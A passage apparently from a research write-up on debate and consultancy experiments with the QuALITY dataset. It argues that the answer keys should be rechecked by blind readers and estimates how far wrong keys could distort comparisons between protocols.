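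Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about fiction without seeing the story or any arguments. Participants chose the keyed answer 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This baseline used only 24 questions, so the difference could be luck. If it is real, people can partly guess from the wording alone which answer the writer will mark as correct, and they would do so on mis-keyed questions as well.

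### Rechecking a key for each protocol

None of the four experiments had new readers recheck its key and then reported, for each protocol, how often judges repeated or corrected the key's errors. The debaters' ratings in Michael and colleagues' study come closest. But the debaters gave them after seeing the keyed answer and arguing for or against it, and the published figures combine debates with consultancies. Reporting the two separately would be an easy first step.

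A proper check of QuALITY's answer key would take little time compared with the experiments themselves. A story takes about 15 to 30 minutes to read. The 47 test questions that Khan and colleagues used come from 47 different stories, so one reader would need at most 24 hours, and three readers about 70 hours in total. Their judges spent over a thousand hours on the project.

The readers should see all four options, but they shouldn't know which answer the key lists or earn a bonus for agreeing with the majority. They could also read the strongest quotations from each side of the debates, which the original readers never had, and mark the passage that settles the question. The experts who annotated the FindTheFlaws dataset similarly marked where a solution goes wrong. Recording the reason lets someone else check the verdict later, so a lone reader who notices a decisive passage needn't be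 outvoted by a majority who missed it.

The 47 questions would probably contain only one or two wrong keys, too few to compare protocols. Khan and colleagues also used 691 questions from the same source with model judges. If 3% of those had wrong keys, that would be about 21 questions. If the judges repeated half of those errors, the 95% confidence interval for the repeat rate would run from about 30% to 70%. But wrong keys at a 3% rate can't change the gap between two protocols by more than six points, so confirming that rate would be enough to show that wrong keys couldn't explain all of a ten-point lead.
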